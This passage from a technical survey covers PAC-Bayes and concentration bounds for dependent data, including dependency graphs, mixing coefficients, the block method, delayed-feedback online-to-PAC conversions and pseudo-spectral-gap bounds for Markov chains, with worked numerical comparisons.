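The proof needs the samples in each group of the cover to be jointly independent. Zhang and Amini guarantee this by defining the dependency graph so that any two disjoint sets of samples with no edge between them must be independent of each other. In the coin example, the graph with no edges violates this condition. Janson avoids the problem by defining covers directly in terms of jointly independent sets and using the graph only to find them.

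The ranking results are not affected, because disjoint pairs of independently drawn documents are jointly independent. But a graph built by testing pairs of variables for dependence does not guarantee joint independence.

Pairwise independence suffices for the chi-squared bound of Alquier and Guedj. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the empirical risk is at most $(1+\bar d)/(4n)$, where $\bar d$ is the average degree of the dependency graph. A single edge among 10,000 samples therefore hardly matters, though the bound still grows quickly with the confidence level and the complexity term. *t-Wise Independence with Local Dependencies* (Gradwohl and Yehudayoff, 2007) proves a deviation bound for the cases between pairwise and full independence, where any $t$ members of an independent set in the graph are jointly independent.

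### Dependent learning tasks

Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, apply fractional covers to data in which each sample is a whole learning task. A system trains on $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each to find a prior that will work well for new tasks. In their illustration, each task is to predict the outcome of a chess game, and two tasks are dependent if they share a player.

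The unknown is now the prior itself, so the theory needs a distribution over priors. One fixes a hyper-prior $\mathcal P$ in advance and chooses a hyper-posterior $\mathcal Q$ after training. Let $Q_i$ be the posterior that the system produces for task $i$ from a prior $P$. Up to smaller terms, the average error on a new task exceeds the average training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac wn}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac{2k}\delta\right)+\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)\big],$$

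where $w$ is the total weight of the cover and $k$ is the number of sets in it. Dependence between tasks enters only through $w$ and $k$. More examples per task shrink the second term but not the first, because however much data each task has, the sample of tasks is still small.

The $\ln k$ term appears because the proof applies Markov's inequality to each group separately. With a cover like the one from all orderings of 1,000 documents, $\ln k$ would be about 5,900. Averaging the groups before applying Markov's inequality, as in the chromatic proof, removes the term. Pentina and Lampert also use the pairwise definition of the graph, so their theorem needs the same correction.

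The other half of their paper combines colouring with martingales. The tasks change over time, and the system learns a transfer algorithm, which solves each task using that task's data and the previous task's data. In their example, the data rotate by 30 degrees from one task to the next, so a good algorithm rotates the previous data by the same angle before adding them to the training set. Pentina and Lampert assume that any given algorithm has the same expected error at every step, whatever happened before the two tasks it uses.

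Consecutive steps overlap. Task 5, for example, is the current task at one step and the previous task at the next. Splitting the steps into even and odd removes the overlap, and within each half the deviations are martingale differences. The proof then uses convexity to recombine the halves. The lemma's exponent is $\lambda^2/(2(n-1))$, but it could be about half as large, because the proof counts $n-1$ terms in each half when there are only about half as many.

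### Variance and forests

Ralaivola and Amini (2015), in *Entropy-Based Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Variables*, bring in the variance, which none of the chromatic bounds so far use. They extend inequalities of Bennett and Talagrand to graph-dependent data, with $\frac{25}{16}\chi^*$ in place of $\chi^*$, and apply them to bipartite ranking. (They too define the graph by pairs.) Their results are not PAC-Bayes bounds, but a PAC-Bayes version follows easily when all groups have the same size. Applying the inequality $e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2$ inside each group gives, for any fixed $\eta\le1$ and a loss between 0 and 1 with variance $\sigma^2(\theta)$,

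$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta N}+(e-2)\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\sigma^2].$$

In the ranking example with 500 effective samples, a variance of 0.01 reduces the gap from 0.087 to 0.022. The gain is smaller with the 0–1 loss because the $\mathrm{kl}$ form already tightens when the error rate is low.

*McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) uses trees instead of colouring. It covers any function of the data that changes little when one sample changes, such as the gap between risk and empirical risk for a stable learning algorithm. As Zhang and Amini describe the method, it sorts the samples into bags so that the links between bags form a forest, a graph without cycles. If each bag holds one sample, the effective size is $n^2/(t + 4e)$, where $t$ is the number of trees in the forest and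 $e$ is the number of edges. Larger bags increase the denominator through the square of their size.

These inequalities limit how often a single predictor's risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than $t$. Ralaivola and colleagues show how to turn such a result into a PAC-Bayes bound. If the probability is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$ for each predictor, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$,

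$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2N/\delta)}{2N-1}}.$$

The table compares the two effective sizes for 10,000 samples, using the bags that Zhang and Amini give for the grid.

| Links among the samples | $\chi^*$ | Effective size by colouring | Effective size by forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One linked pair | 2 | 5,000 | 9,997 |
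| Separate clusters of ten | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A chain, each linked to the next | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| A 100 × 100 grid, each linked to its neighbours | 2 | 5,000 | 38 |
| All linked to all | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The forest-based bound is better when the dependency graph has only a few isolated links, and much worse when the graph is a grid. For an average loss, one can compute both effective sample sizes from the graph before seeing the data and use the larger.

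### Weak dependence counts as much as strong

The last row of the table covers data with very different strengths of dependence. If all 10,000 samples are copies of one message, an effective size of 1 is correct. If instead the losses on any two messages have a correlation of 0.0001, perhaps because all the senders read the same news, the variance of the empirical risk is only about twice that for independent messages, which corresponds to an effective size of 5,000. The bound is the same in both cases because the graph is the same. In their conclusion, Ralaivola and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works by "disregarding the magnitude of the dependencies".

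*Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables* (Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin, 2018) relaxes the rule that samples in the same group must be independent. It measures the dependence between two sets of variables by taking one event from each set and finding the largest possible difference between the probability that both happen and the product of their probabilities. A group of samples counts as independent if this measure, averaged over its members in a suitable order, is at most a threshold $\gamma$. In a series of five observations that all depend on each other, ignoring the dependence between observations three or more steps apart reduces the number of groups from five to three.

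For a single predictor with a loss between 0 and 1, the probability of a gap larger than $t$ is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{nt^2}{2\chi_\gamma}\right)+18\,n\gamma\sqrt{\frac2t},$$

where $\chi_\gamma$ is the number of groups. The second term is the price of treating weakly dependent samples as independent. For $n=10{,}000$ and $t=0.15$, it stays below 0.025 only if $\gamma$ is below about $4\times10^{-8}$. The correlation of 0.0001 in the message example is far too strong for this. Lampert and colleagues also prove a lower bound with a term proportional to $n\gamma$, using fair coin tosses of which any $n-1$ are independent but all $n$ together are not.

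Dependence that halves at every step does fall below this threshold, after about 25 steps. Time series therefore suit this approach better than data in which every sample is slightly related to every other. Ralaivola and colleagues had already treated time series in a similar way, replacing distant blocks of observations with independent copies and adding the resulting error to the failure probability.

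## Mixing conditions for time series

In a time series, every observation may depend at least slightly on all the earlier ones. The dependency graph then links every pair of observations, so a chromatic bound gives an effective sample size of 1. Mixing conditions instead describe how quickly the dependence fades as observations get further apart in time. For a stationary series, they lead to bounds on the long-run risk, which martingale bounds do not control.

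### Three coefficients

Take a stationary series and a moment $t$. Let $A$ be any event that the observations up to time $t$ determine, and $B$ any event that the observations from time $t+k$ onwards determine. Three coefficients measure the dependence across the gap of $k$ steps:

$$\alpha(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|P(A\cap B)-P(A)P(B)\big|,$$
$$\beta(k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{B}\big|P(B\mid\text{past})-P(B)\big|\Big],\qquad \varphi(k)=\sup_{A,B}\big|P(B\mid A)-P(B)\big|.$$

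The coefficient $\alpha$ is the largest error one can make in a joint probability by treating a past event and a future event as independent. It never exceeds 1/4. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average, over possible pasts, of the total variation distance between the distribution of the future given that past and its unconditional distribution. The coefficient $\varphi$ is the largest such distance over all possible pasts, however unlikely. A series is $\alpha$-mixing if $\alpha(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, and $\beta$-mixing and $\varphi$-mixing are defined in the same way.

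Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, gives the inequalities $2\alpha(k)\le\beta(k)\le\varphi(k)$. So $\varphi$-mixing implies $\beta$-mixing, which implies $\alpha$-mixing. (Confusingly, "strong mixing" is the usual name for $\alpha$-mixing, the weakest of the three.)

The chain that rarely switches between calm and crisis shows how the coefficients compare. Its switching probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, so the influence of the present state shrinks by a factor of $1-0.01-0.04=0.95$ per step. The coefficients are

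$$\alpha(k)=0.16\times0.95^k,\qquad\beta(k)=0.32\times0.95^k,\qquad\varphi(k)=0.8\times0.95^k.$$

The last coefficient is the largest because crises are uncommon and a crisis now changes the forecast far more than a calm step does. Bradley explains that, for a stationary chain with finitely many states, either all three coefficients go to zero exponentially fast or none goes to zero.

A series with infinitely many states can be $\beta$-mixing without being $\varphi$-mixing. Let $X_t=\frac12X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ with independent standard normal $\varepsilon_t$. This series is $\beta$-mixing at an exponential rate, because $\beta(k)$ averages over pasts and extreme values are too rare to change the average much. But if $X_0$ exceeds $c\cdot2^k$ for a large constant $c$, then $X_k$ is almost certainly far above its usual range. Since $\varphi(k)$ is a supremum over all pasts of positive probability,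 $\varphi(k)=1$ for every $k$, so the series is not $\varphi$-mixing.

Bradley also cites a Markov chain that is $\alpha$-mixing but not $\beta$-mixing. Its state space must be uncountable, since the two conditions are equivalent for stationary chains with countably many states.

### The block method

Bin Yu's block method from 1994 replaces a dependent series with independent blocks. Ralaivola and colleagues use it to derive a PAC-Bayes bound from their chromatic bound.

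1. Cut the $n$ observations into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$, so that $n=2\mu a$.
2. Keep every second block. The $\mu$ kept blocks have gaps of $a$ steps between them.
3. Replace the kept blocks with independent blocks that have the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$, because each of the $\mu-1$ gaps adds an error of at most $\beta(a)$.
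4. Apply the chromatic bound to the independent blocks. Observations in the same position within different blocks are independent, so there are $a$ groups of $\mu$ observations, and the effective sample size is $\mu$.
5. Do the same for the blocks left out in step 2, and combine the two halves with a union bound and the convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$.

For the 0–1 loss the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

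$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\big)\le\frac1\mu\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2(\mu+1)}{\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a)}\right].$$

To account for the dependence, we subtract $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ from the failure probability $\delta$. If this amount exceeds $\delta$, there is no bound.

Longer blocks reduce this penalty but leave fewer blocks. The table shows the trade-off at 95% confidence for 10,000 steps of the chain and one rule, fixed in advance, with an observed error rate of 12%.

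| Block length $a$ | Blocks in each half, $\mu$ | Failure probability spent on dependence | Upper limit on the long-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.186 | none |
| 125 | 40 | 0.041 | 43% |
| 200 | 25 | 0.0005 | 47% |
| 250 | 20 | 0.00003 | 51% |
| 500 | 10 | below $10^{-9}$ | 65% |

The best block length, about 135 steps, gives a limit of 42%. The analyst has to choose the length before seeing the data, or divide $\delta$ among several candidate lengths.

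The bound is very loose. Its effective sample size is 37, while the average loss in this chain has the same variance as an average over about 1,240 independent steps. The blocks must be long because the bound multiplies $\beta(a)$ by the number of gaps, and each block counts as one observation regardless of its length.

For this chain, the mixing time is too short to use as the block length. The mixing time is usually defined as the number of steps after which the chain is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution from any starting state, which is 23 steps here. Blocks of that length would add $2\times216\times0.098\approx42$ to the failure probability, so the bound would be vacuous.

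In their appendix, Ralaivola and colleagues give another bound, for $\varphi$-mixing series, that subtracts nothing from the failure probability. It uses a concentration inequality by Leonid Kontorovich and Kavita Ramanan, and the dependence enters through the square of $1+2\sum_k\varphi(k)$. In the example this sum is 31.4, and the bound on the gap is 1.14, which is vacuous.

### Voting classifiers and spaced samples

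Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, apply the block method to weighted votes. Each of $H$ base classifiers outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the vote $F$ is their weighted average. The margin of the vote on a labelled example is $yF(x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. It is positive if the vote is right, and larger if the vote is more decisive. For a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every vote has an error rate of at most

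$$\widehat T(\theta)+\frac4\theta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H)}{\mu}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad\delta'=\delta-4(\mu-1)\beta(a),$$

where $\widehat T(\theta)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, so this is not a PAC-Bayes bound. With 100 base classifiers, $\theta=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last two terms add up to more than 1 unless there are at least 305 blocks in each half. The chain would need over 100,000 steps to supply them.

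Their transfer theorem matters more for PAC-Bayes. Suppose we keep only every $a$-th observation, $q$ in all. Any i.i.d. guarantee whose failure depends only on these observations still holds, with its failure probability raised by at most $(q-1)\beta(a)$. This includes any PAC-Bayes certificate for i.i.d. data, provided that we compute the empirical risk on the spaced observations.

In the example, allocating half of $\delta$ to dependence allows a spacing of 134 steps, which leaves 75 observations. If the rule errs on nine of them, again 12%, the Langford–Seeger bound limits the long-run risk to 32%, compared with 42% from the block method. Discarding over 99% of the data gives a tighter bound here. The average over the whole series estimates the risk better, but the block bound does not reflect this, and a union bound over its two halves loosens it further.

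### Bounding the covariances

The chi-squared bound of Alquier and Guedj needs only the second moment $M_2$ of the deviation between risk and empirical risk, which is a sum of covariances between losses. A covariance between two variables with values in $[0,1]$ is at most the $\alpha$-coefficient of the information they depend on. So for losses between 0 and 1, with $\alpha_j$ the coefficient between two single observations $j$ steps apart,

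$$M_2\le\frac1n\sum_{j\in\mathbb{Z}}\alpha_j.$$

If the sum is finite, the bound keeps the $n^{-1/2}$ rate without blocks or a deduction from $\delta$. For the chain, the sum is at most $0.25+2\times0.16\times19=6.33$. At 95% confidence, this bounds the gap for one rule by 0.11, compared with 0.30 for the block method. The advantage disappears when the posterior depends on the data. For a choice among 100 rules, the chi-squared divergence multiplies the bound by ten and makes it vacuous, while the block method's bound rises only to 0.39.

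With unbounded losses, a covariance can be large even when $\alpha_j$ is small, because two rare but huge losses may coincide. Alquier and Guedj therefore use an inequality that combines mixing with moments. For $s>2$ and $1/r+2/s=1$,

$$M_2\le\frac8n\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta)^s]\big)^{2/s}\Big]\;\sum_{j\in\mathbb{Z}}\alpha_j^{1/r}.$$

(Their proposition omits the factor 8 that their proof produces.) The exponent is $1/r=1-2/s$, so fewer moments require faster mixing. If the loss has four finite moments, $\sum_j\sqrt{\alpha_j}$ must be finite, and if it has only three, $\sum_j\alpha_j^{1/3}$ must be finite. As $s$ approaches 2, the exponent goes to zero and the sum diverges unless the dependence stops after some number of steps, so finite variance alone is not enough for this argument.

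It is enough if the series is $\varphi$-mixing. Bradley lists an inequality that limits the correlation between any two finite-variance functions of the past and the future to $2\sqrt{\varphi(k)}$. Putting this into the sum of covariances gives

$$M_2\le\frac{s^2}{n}\Big(1+4\sum_{k\ge1}\sqrt{\varphi(k)}\Big),$$

where $s^2$ is once more the variance of the loss averaged over the prior.

### Autoregression with heavy tails

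Alquier and Guedj work out the case of predicting $Y_i$ from $Y_{i-1}$ with a straight line. The predictor $\theta$ has two weights, an intercept and a slope, and the loss is $(Y_i-\theta_1-\theta_2Y_{i-1})^2$. They take $s=r=3$. The third moment of a squared error is a sixth moment of the data, and elementary inequalities give

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta)^3]\le32\,\big(1+4\|\theta\|^6\big)\big(1+\mathbb{E}[Y^6]\big).$$

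With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\sqrt{\frac{\nu\,(1+\chi^2(\rho\|\pi))}{n\delta}},$$
$$\nu=81\,\big(1+\mathbb{E}[Y^6]\big)^{2/3}\Big(1+4\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\theta\|^6\Big)\sum_{j\in\mathbb{Z}}\alpha_j^{1/3}.$$

The constant 81 is $8\times32^{2/3}$, rounded up. The published version has 32 instead of 81 and $\mathbb{E}[Y^6]$ without the added 1, but its derivation does not support that form. Here $\alpha_j$ refers to the pairs $(Y_{i-1},Y_i)$.

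Alquier and Guedj present this as the first PAC or PAC-Bayes bound for a time series without bounded losses or exponential moments. It extends the theory, but the bound is loose even in a simple example. Suppose $Y_t$ repeats its previous value with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes a fresh value from a Student distribution with seven degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, so that its sixth moment is 125. With a uniform prior on $[-1,1]^2$, $\nu$ is about 51,000. At $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is 10 even if the posterior equals the prior, while always predicting zero has a risk of 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about a million observations.

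Much of this comes from the general covariance inequality. For the rule that always predicts zero, the variance of the empirical risk is $12/n$, but the inequality with $s=3$ bounds it by about $1{,}350/n$, even with the exact third moment of the loss. Bounding that moment with the elementary inequalities raises this to about $13{,}700/n$. The series is also $\varphi$-mixing, with $\varphi(k)=2^{-k}$, and the bound that uses only the variance of the loss gives $43/n$. When $\varphi$-mixing is plausible, it is therefore worth assuming, because it gives a smaller constant and requires only a fourth moment of $Y$ instead of a sixth.

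For weights in $[-1,1]$, the risk of the posterior that minimises the bound exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most a constant times $(n\delta)^{-1/4}$. Halving this limit takes 16 times as much data.

### Weak dependence

Mixing coefficients cover every event, including events that no reasonable loss depends on. This excludes some very tame series. Let

$$X_t=\tfrac12(X_{t-1}+\xi_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ is 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. Written in binary, $X_t$ is $0.\xi_t\xi_{t-1}\xi_{t-2}\ldots$, so each step pushes a new digit in at the front. Deleting the first $k$ digits of $X_k$ recovers $X_0$ exactly. Whether $X_0$ is below 1/2 is thus an event of the past and also of the distant future, and $\alpha(k)=1/4$ for every $k$. The series fails all three mixing conditions, although $X_0$ changes the value of $X_k$ by at most $2^{-k}$.

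*Model selection for weakly dependent time series forecasting* (Alquier and Wintenberger, 2009) gives the coin-toss series as an example and uses a dependence coefficient that suits it. The coefficient $\vartheta$ is the largest effect that knowing the past can have on the expected value of a 1-Lipschitz function of the future, meaning a function that changes by no more than the total change in its arguments. For the coin-toss series, $\vartheta$ is at most 1/2. Bounded $\varphi$-mixing series with a finite sum of coefficients also have a finite $\vartheta$.

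Their loss is the absolute error of a forecast from the last $p$ values, where a change in those values alters the forecast by at most $L$ times as much. If the observations never exceed $B$ in size, an inequality of Emmanuel Rio bounds the exponential moment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(R-r)}\big]\le\exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2\kappa^2}{n(1-p/n)^2}\right),\qquad\kappa=\frac{(1+L)(B+\vartheta)}{\sqrt2}.$$

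The rest of the classical proof is unchanged. For the coin-toss series and 100 forecasts of the form $\theta X_{t-1}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is about 2.12. At $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.117. For independent data it would be 0.0195. The mixing conditions above give no useful bound for this series.

Alquier and Wintenberger prove an oracle inequality rather than a certificate. It compares the predictor that a procedure selects with the best one available. The procedure draws a predictor from a Gibbs distribution for each candidate model (for example, one model for each number of past values used) and then uses a penalty to choose among the models. With high probability, the selected predictor's risk exceeds that of the best predictor in any model of dimension $d$ by at most a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}\,\ln^{5/2}n$. A second version allows unbounded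 observations, but it requires the random shocks that drive the series to have a finite exponential moment, so it does not cover heavy tails.

The procedure does not use $\vartheta$. Its penalty has $(1+L)^2\ln^3n$ in place of the theoretical $\kappa^2$, because the logarithm eventually exceeds any constant. This penalty was far too large in simulations with 500 observations, where the procedure always selected a model with one past value although the series depended on three. Alquier and Wintenberger therefore replaced the factor $K=2(\log n)^{3/2}$ with 0.1. They put $K$ at about 9, though it is 31 with natural logarithms. The penalty contains $K^2$, so the change reduced it at least 8,000-fold. With the smaller penalty, their forecasts matched those of a standard procedure on series with Gaussian noise. On series with skewed noise, their forecasts had a smaller absolute error and a larger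 squared error, as one would expect from a method that targets absolute error.

*Prediction of time series by statistical learning* (Alquier, Li and Wintenberger, 2012) later extended the approach to other losses and faster rates. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier and William Kengne, 2024) studies deep networks. "Minimax optimal" means that no method can have a better worst-case rate over a given class of problems. Like the oracle inequalities, such results describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but do not certify a particular trained network.

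### A prediction game with delayed feedback

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) derives a PAC-Bayes bound using online learning, the study of decisions made in sequence. It builds on a method that Gábor Lugosi and Gergely Neu introduced for i.i.d. data, which translates the problem into an imaginary game.

In round $t$ a player chooses a distribution $P_t$ over predictors, pays the average under $P_t$ of the cost $c_t(\theta)=\ell_t(\theta)-R(\theta)$, and then sees the $t$-th observation. The player's regret against a posterior $\rho$ is the player's total cost minus the total cost of using $\rho$ in every round. By adding and subtracting the player's own costs, one obtains

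$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]=\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(\rho)}n-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_t}[c_t(\theta)].$$

The game need not be played, because the proof only requires that some strategy with a small regret exists. Exponential weighting with a step size $\eta$ has regret at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\eta+\eta n/2$. The last sum does not involve the posterior, and for i.i.d. data each of its terms has mean zero given the past, so martingale inequalities apply.

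In a dependent series the player could exploit yesterday's observation, and the terms would no longer have mean zero. Abélès and colleagues prevent this by delaying the feedback, so that $P_t$ may depend only on observations up to time $t-d$. They assume that for every predictor and every past,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta)-\ell_t(\theta)\,\big|\,Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-d}\big]\le\phi_d.$$

The delay makes the player's task harder. One can run $d$ copies of a strategy, each playing every $d$-th round, which gives a regret as large as if there were only $n/d$ observations. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

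$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta2+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The remaining dependence $\phi_d$ is added to the gap, whereas in the block method it is multiplied by the number of blocks and reduces the allowed failure probability. A moderately small $\phi_d$ is therefore enough, and the delay can be shorter than a block would have to be. For the chain, the best delay is about 65 steps for one rule and 45 for a choice among 100 rules.

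The table compares the methods on 10,000 steps of the chain at 95% confidence, with an observed error rate of 12%. The coefficients are exact, and each method uses only those coefficients and the fact that the loss is 0 or 1.

| Method | Coefficient | Gap for one rule | Gap for a choice among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Ralaivola and colleagues | $\beta$ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Spaced observations, Habib and Shihab | $\beta$ | 0.20 | 0.26 |
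| Delayed feedback, Abélès and colleagues | $\varphi$ | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Covariances, Alquier and Guedj | $\alpha$ | 0.11 | vacuous |

The ranking changes if the dependence fades slowly. If the coefficients fall like $1/k^2$, for example, the block method's gap shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, because the blocks have to get longer as the series does. The gap shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$ with delayed feedback and still like $n^{-1/2}$ with the covariance bound.

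The assumption on $\phi_d$ concerns only the expected loss, and Abélès and colleagues point out that it can be much weaker than a mixing condition. The rule in the example errs on 5% of calm steps and 40% of crisis steps, so for this rule $\phi_d$ is $0.07\times0.95^d$ instead of $0.8\times0.95^d$. With no extra delay ($d=1$), the gap is then 0.09. But using this value requires already knowing the rule's error rate in each state, which we were trying to learn from the data.

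In another respect, the assumption is stronger than they suggest. A $\beta$-mixing series with bounded losses need not satisfy it, although they state that it always does. Their condition must hold for every past, as with $\varphi$, while $\beta$ averages over pasts. Consider the Gaussian series from the start of this section, with a loss of 1 when $X_t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The long-run risk is 1/2, but the expected loss after a sufficiently negative $X_{t-d}$ is almost zero. So $\phi_d$ is 1/2 for every delay $d$, although the series is $\beta$-mixing at an exponential rate.

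Abélès and colleagues extend the result to predictors that use the whole past, such as recurrent neural networks, if the influence of old inputs on the loss fades. Their *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) adapts the game to data without a time order, such as house prices, where neighbouring houses are strongly related and distant ones barely. Dependence decays with distance in a graph, whereas a dependency graph records only whether two samples may be dependent. Splitting the samples into groups whose members are at least $d$ links apart takes $d$ groups on a line but about $d^2/2$ on a square grid. At $d=10$, each group has 1,000 samples for a line of 10,000 and 200 for a 100 × 100 grid, so the bound is weaker for spatial data at the same rate of decay.

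### Unknown coefficients

All these bounds contain numbers that the analyst does not know. Habib and Shihab explicitly require a known upper limit on $\beta(k)$ before the analyst chooses the spacing, and they do not accept an estimate from the same data. Alquier and Wintenberger consider it impossible to estimate their coefficients efficiently.

Alquier and Wintenberger leave the coefficients out of their procedure, but their guarantee still relies on the assumption. It loses its extra error term only when $(B+\vartheta)^2/2$ is at most $\ln^3n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and observations between 0 and 1, this requires $\vartheta$ to be below about 38. If we record the state of the chain as 0 or 1, $\vartheta$ is about 15, but it rises to about 1,600 if the chain switches a hundred times less often.

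A wrong guess can invalidate the certificate without any visible sign. Suppose a rule errs on 5% of calm steps and on every crisis step, so its long-run risk is 24%. An analyst who applies the covariance bound with the original switching probabilities adds 0.11 to the empirical risk. If switches are actually a hundred times rarer, 29% of samples contain no crisis, as before, and give a certificate of about 16%, well below the true risk. The bound then fails at least 29% of the time, although it should fail at most 5% of the time.

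Checking the sample for dependence would make matters worse. During a long calm spell the rule's errors are independent, so the coefficients estimated from this sample would be close to zero. The analyst would then use the i.i.d. formula and certify a risk of about 6%.

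## Markov chains, and estimating dependence from the data

Methods for estimating the unknown dependence coefficients are most developed for Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state, so counting transitions gives an estimate of the transition probabilities.

PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data have existed since 2011, but they have always contained unknown constants. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) reviews these bounds. Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2011) treated decision problems with Markov dynamics, using coefficients that describe how fast the chain settles down. Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2021) used $\alpha$-mixing coefficients. Eringis and colleagues (2021) covered linear time-invariant systems, a standard model in control engineering in which the next state is a fixed linear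 function of the current state, plus noise.

### How fast a chain forgets

A distribution over states is stationary if a chain that starts from it has the same distribution one step later. The chain that rarely switches has a stationary distribution of 80% calm and 20% crisis, and a mixing time of 23 steps.

The pseudo-spectral gap, which Daniel Paulin introduced, measures forgetting through a round trip. Draw a state from the stationary distribution, trace the chain $k$ steps back into its past, and run it forward $k$ steps with fresh randomness. Let $\Lambda_k$ be the largest correlation that any function of the state can have between the start and the end of this trip. (Algebraically, it is the second-largest eigenvalue of the operator $(P^*)^kP^k$, where $P$ describes one step forward and $P^*$ one step back.) Then

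$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=\max_{k\ge1}\frac{1-\Lambda_k}{k}.$$

The pseudo-spectral gap $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 for independent samples. The two-state chain is reversible, so $k$ steps forwards and $k$ steps backwards are equivalent to $2k$ ordinary steps, and $\Lambda_k=0.95^{2k}$. The maximum over $k$ is at $k=1$, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=1-0.95^2=0.0975$.

Longer trips matter when the chain is not reversible. Suppose each observation is a pair, today's state and tomorrow's, as in one-step forecasting. A one-step trip goes back to yesterday's pair, which already contains today's state, so the return redraws only tomorrow's state. Hence $\Lambda_1=1$, and $k=1$ contributes nothing. For pairs from the two-state chain, the maximum is 0.067, at $k=5$.

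Any chain with a finite mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ has $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\ge1/(2t_{\mathrm{mix}})$. The coin-toss series from the previous section, $X_t=\frac12(X_{t-1}+\xi_t)$, has $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=0$, because going back $k$ steps deletes its first $k$ binary digits and going forward $k$ steps replaces them, which leaves the later digits unchanged. The weak-dependence bound of Alquier and Wintenberger covers this series, but bounds based on the pseudo-spectral gap do not.

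### The bound and its effective sample size

Karagulyan and Alquier consider a stationary chain of inputs $U_1,\dots,U_n$ with labels that depend only on the current input, and a loss between 0 and $c$. Fix the prior, $\delta$ and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and $n/10$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{2\lambda c^2\big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}\big)}{n-10\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}.$$

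The proof is the classical i.i.d. one, except that it bounds the exponential moment with Paulin's Bernstein inequality for Markov chains instead of independence and Hoeffding's lemma.

Write $x$ for $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)$. With the best $\lambda$, the two added terms come to

$$\sqrt{\frac{8c^2x}{n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}\Big(1+\frac1{n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}\Big)}+\frac{10x}{n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}.$$

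$n$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ appear only as the product $n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$, which Karagulyan and Alquier suggest treating as an effective sample size. For 10,000 steps of the two-state chain it is 975. This is reasonable, since the average loss in this chain has the same variance as an average over about 1,240 independent steps.

The constants, however, are much larger than in the i.i.d. case. For one rule and 95% confidence, the bound adds 0.19 to the empirical risk, as much as the classical bound adds with 43 independent samples. Part of the gap arises because the theorem replaces the variance of the loss with $c^2$, although a loss between 0 and $c$ has a variance of at most $c^2/4$. Using $c^2/4$ instead, the bound adds 0.11 for one rule and 0.20 for a choice among 100. For the same choice among 100 rules, the best mixing bound, which used spaced observations, added 0.26.

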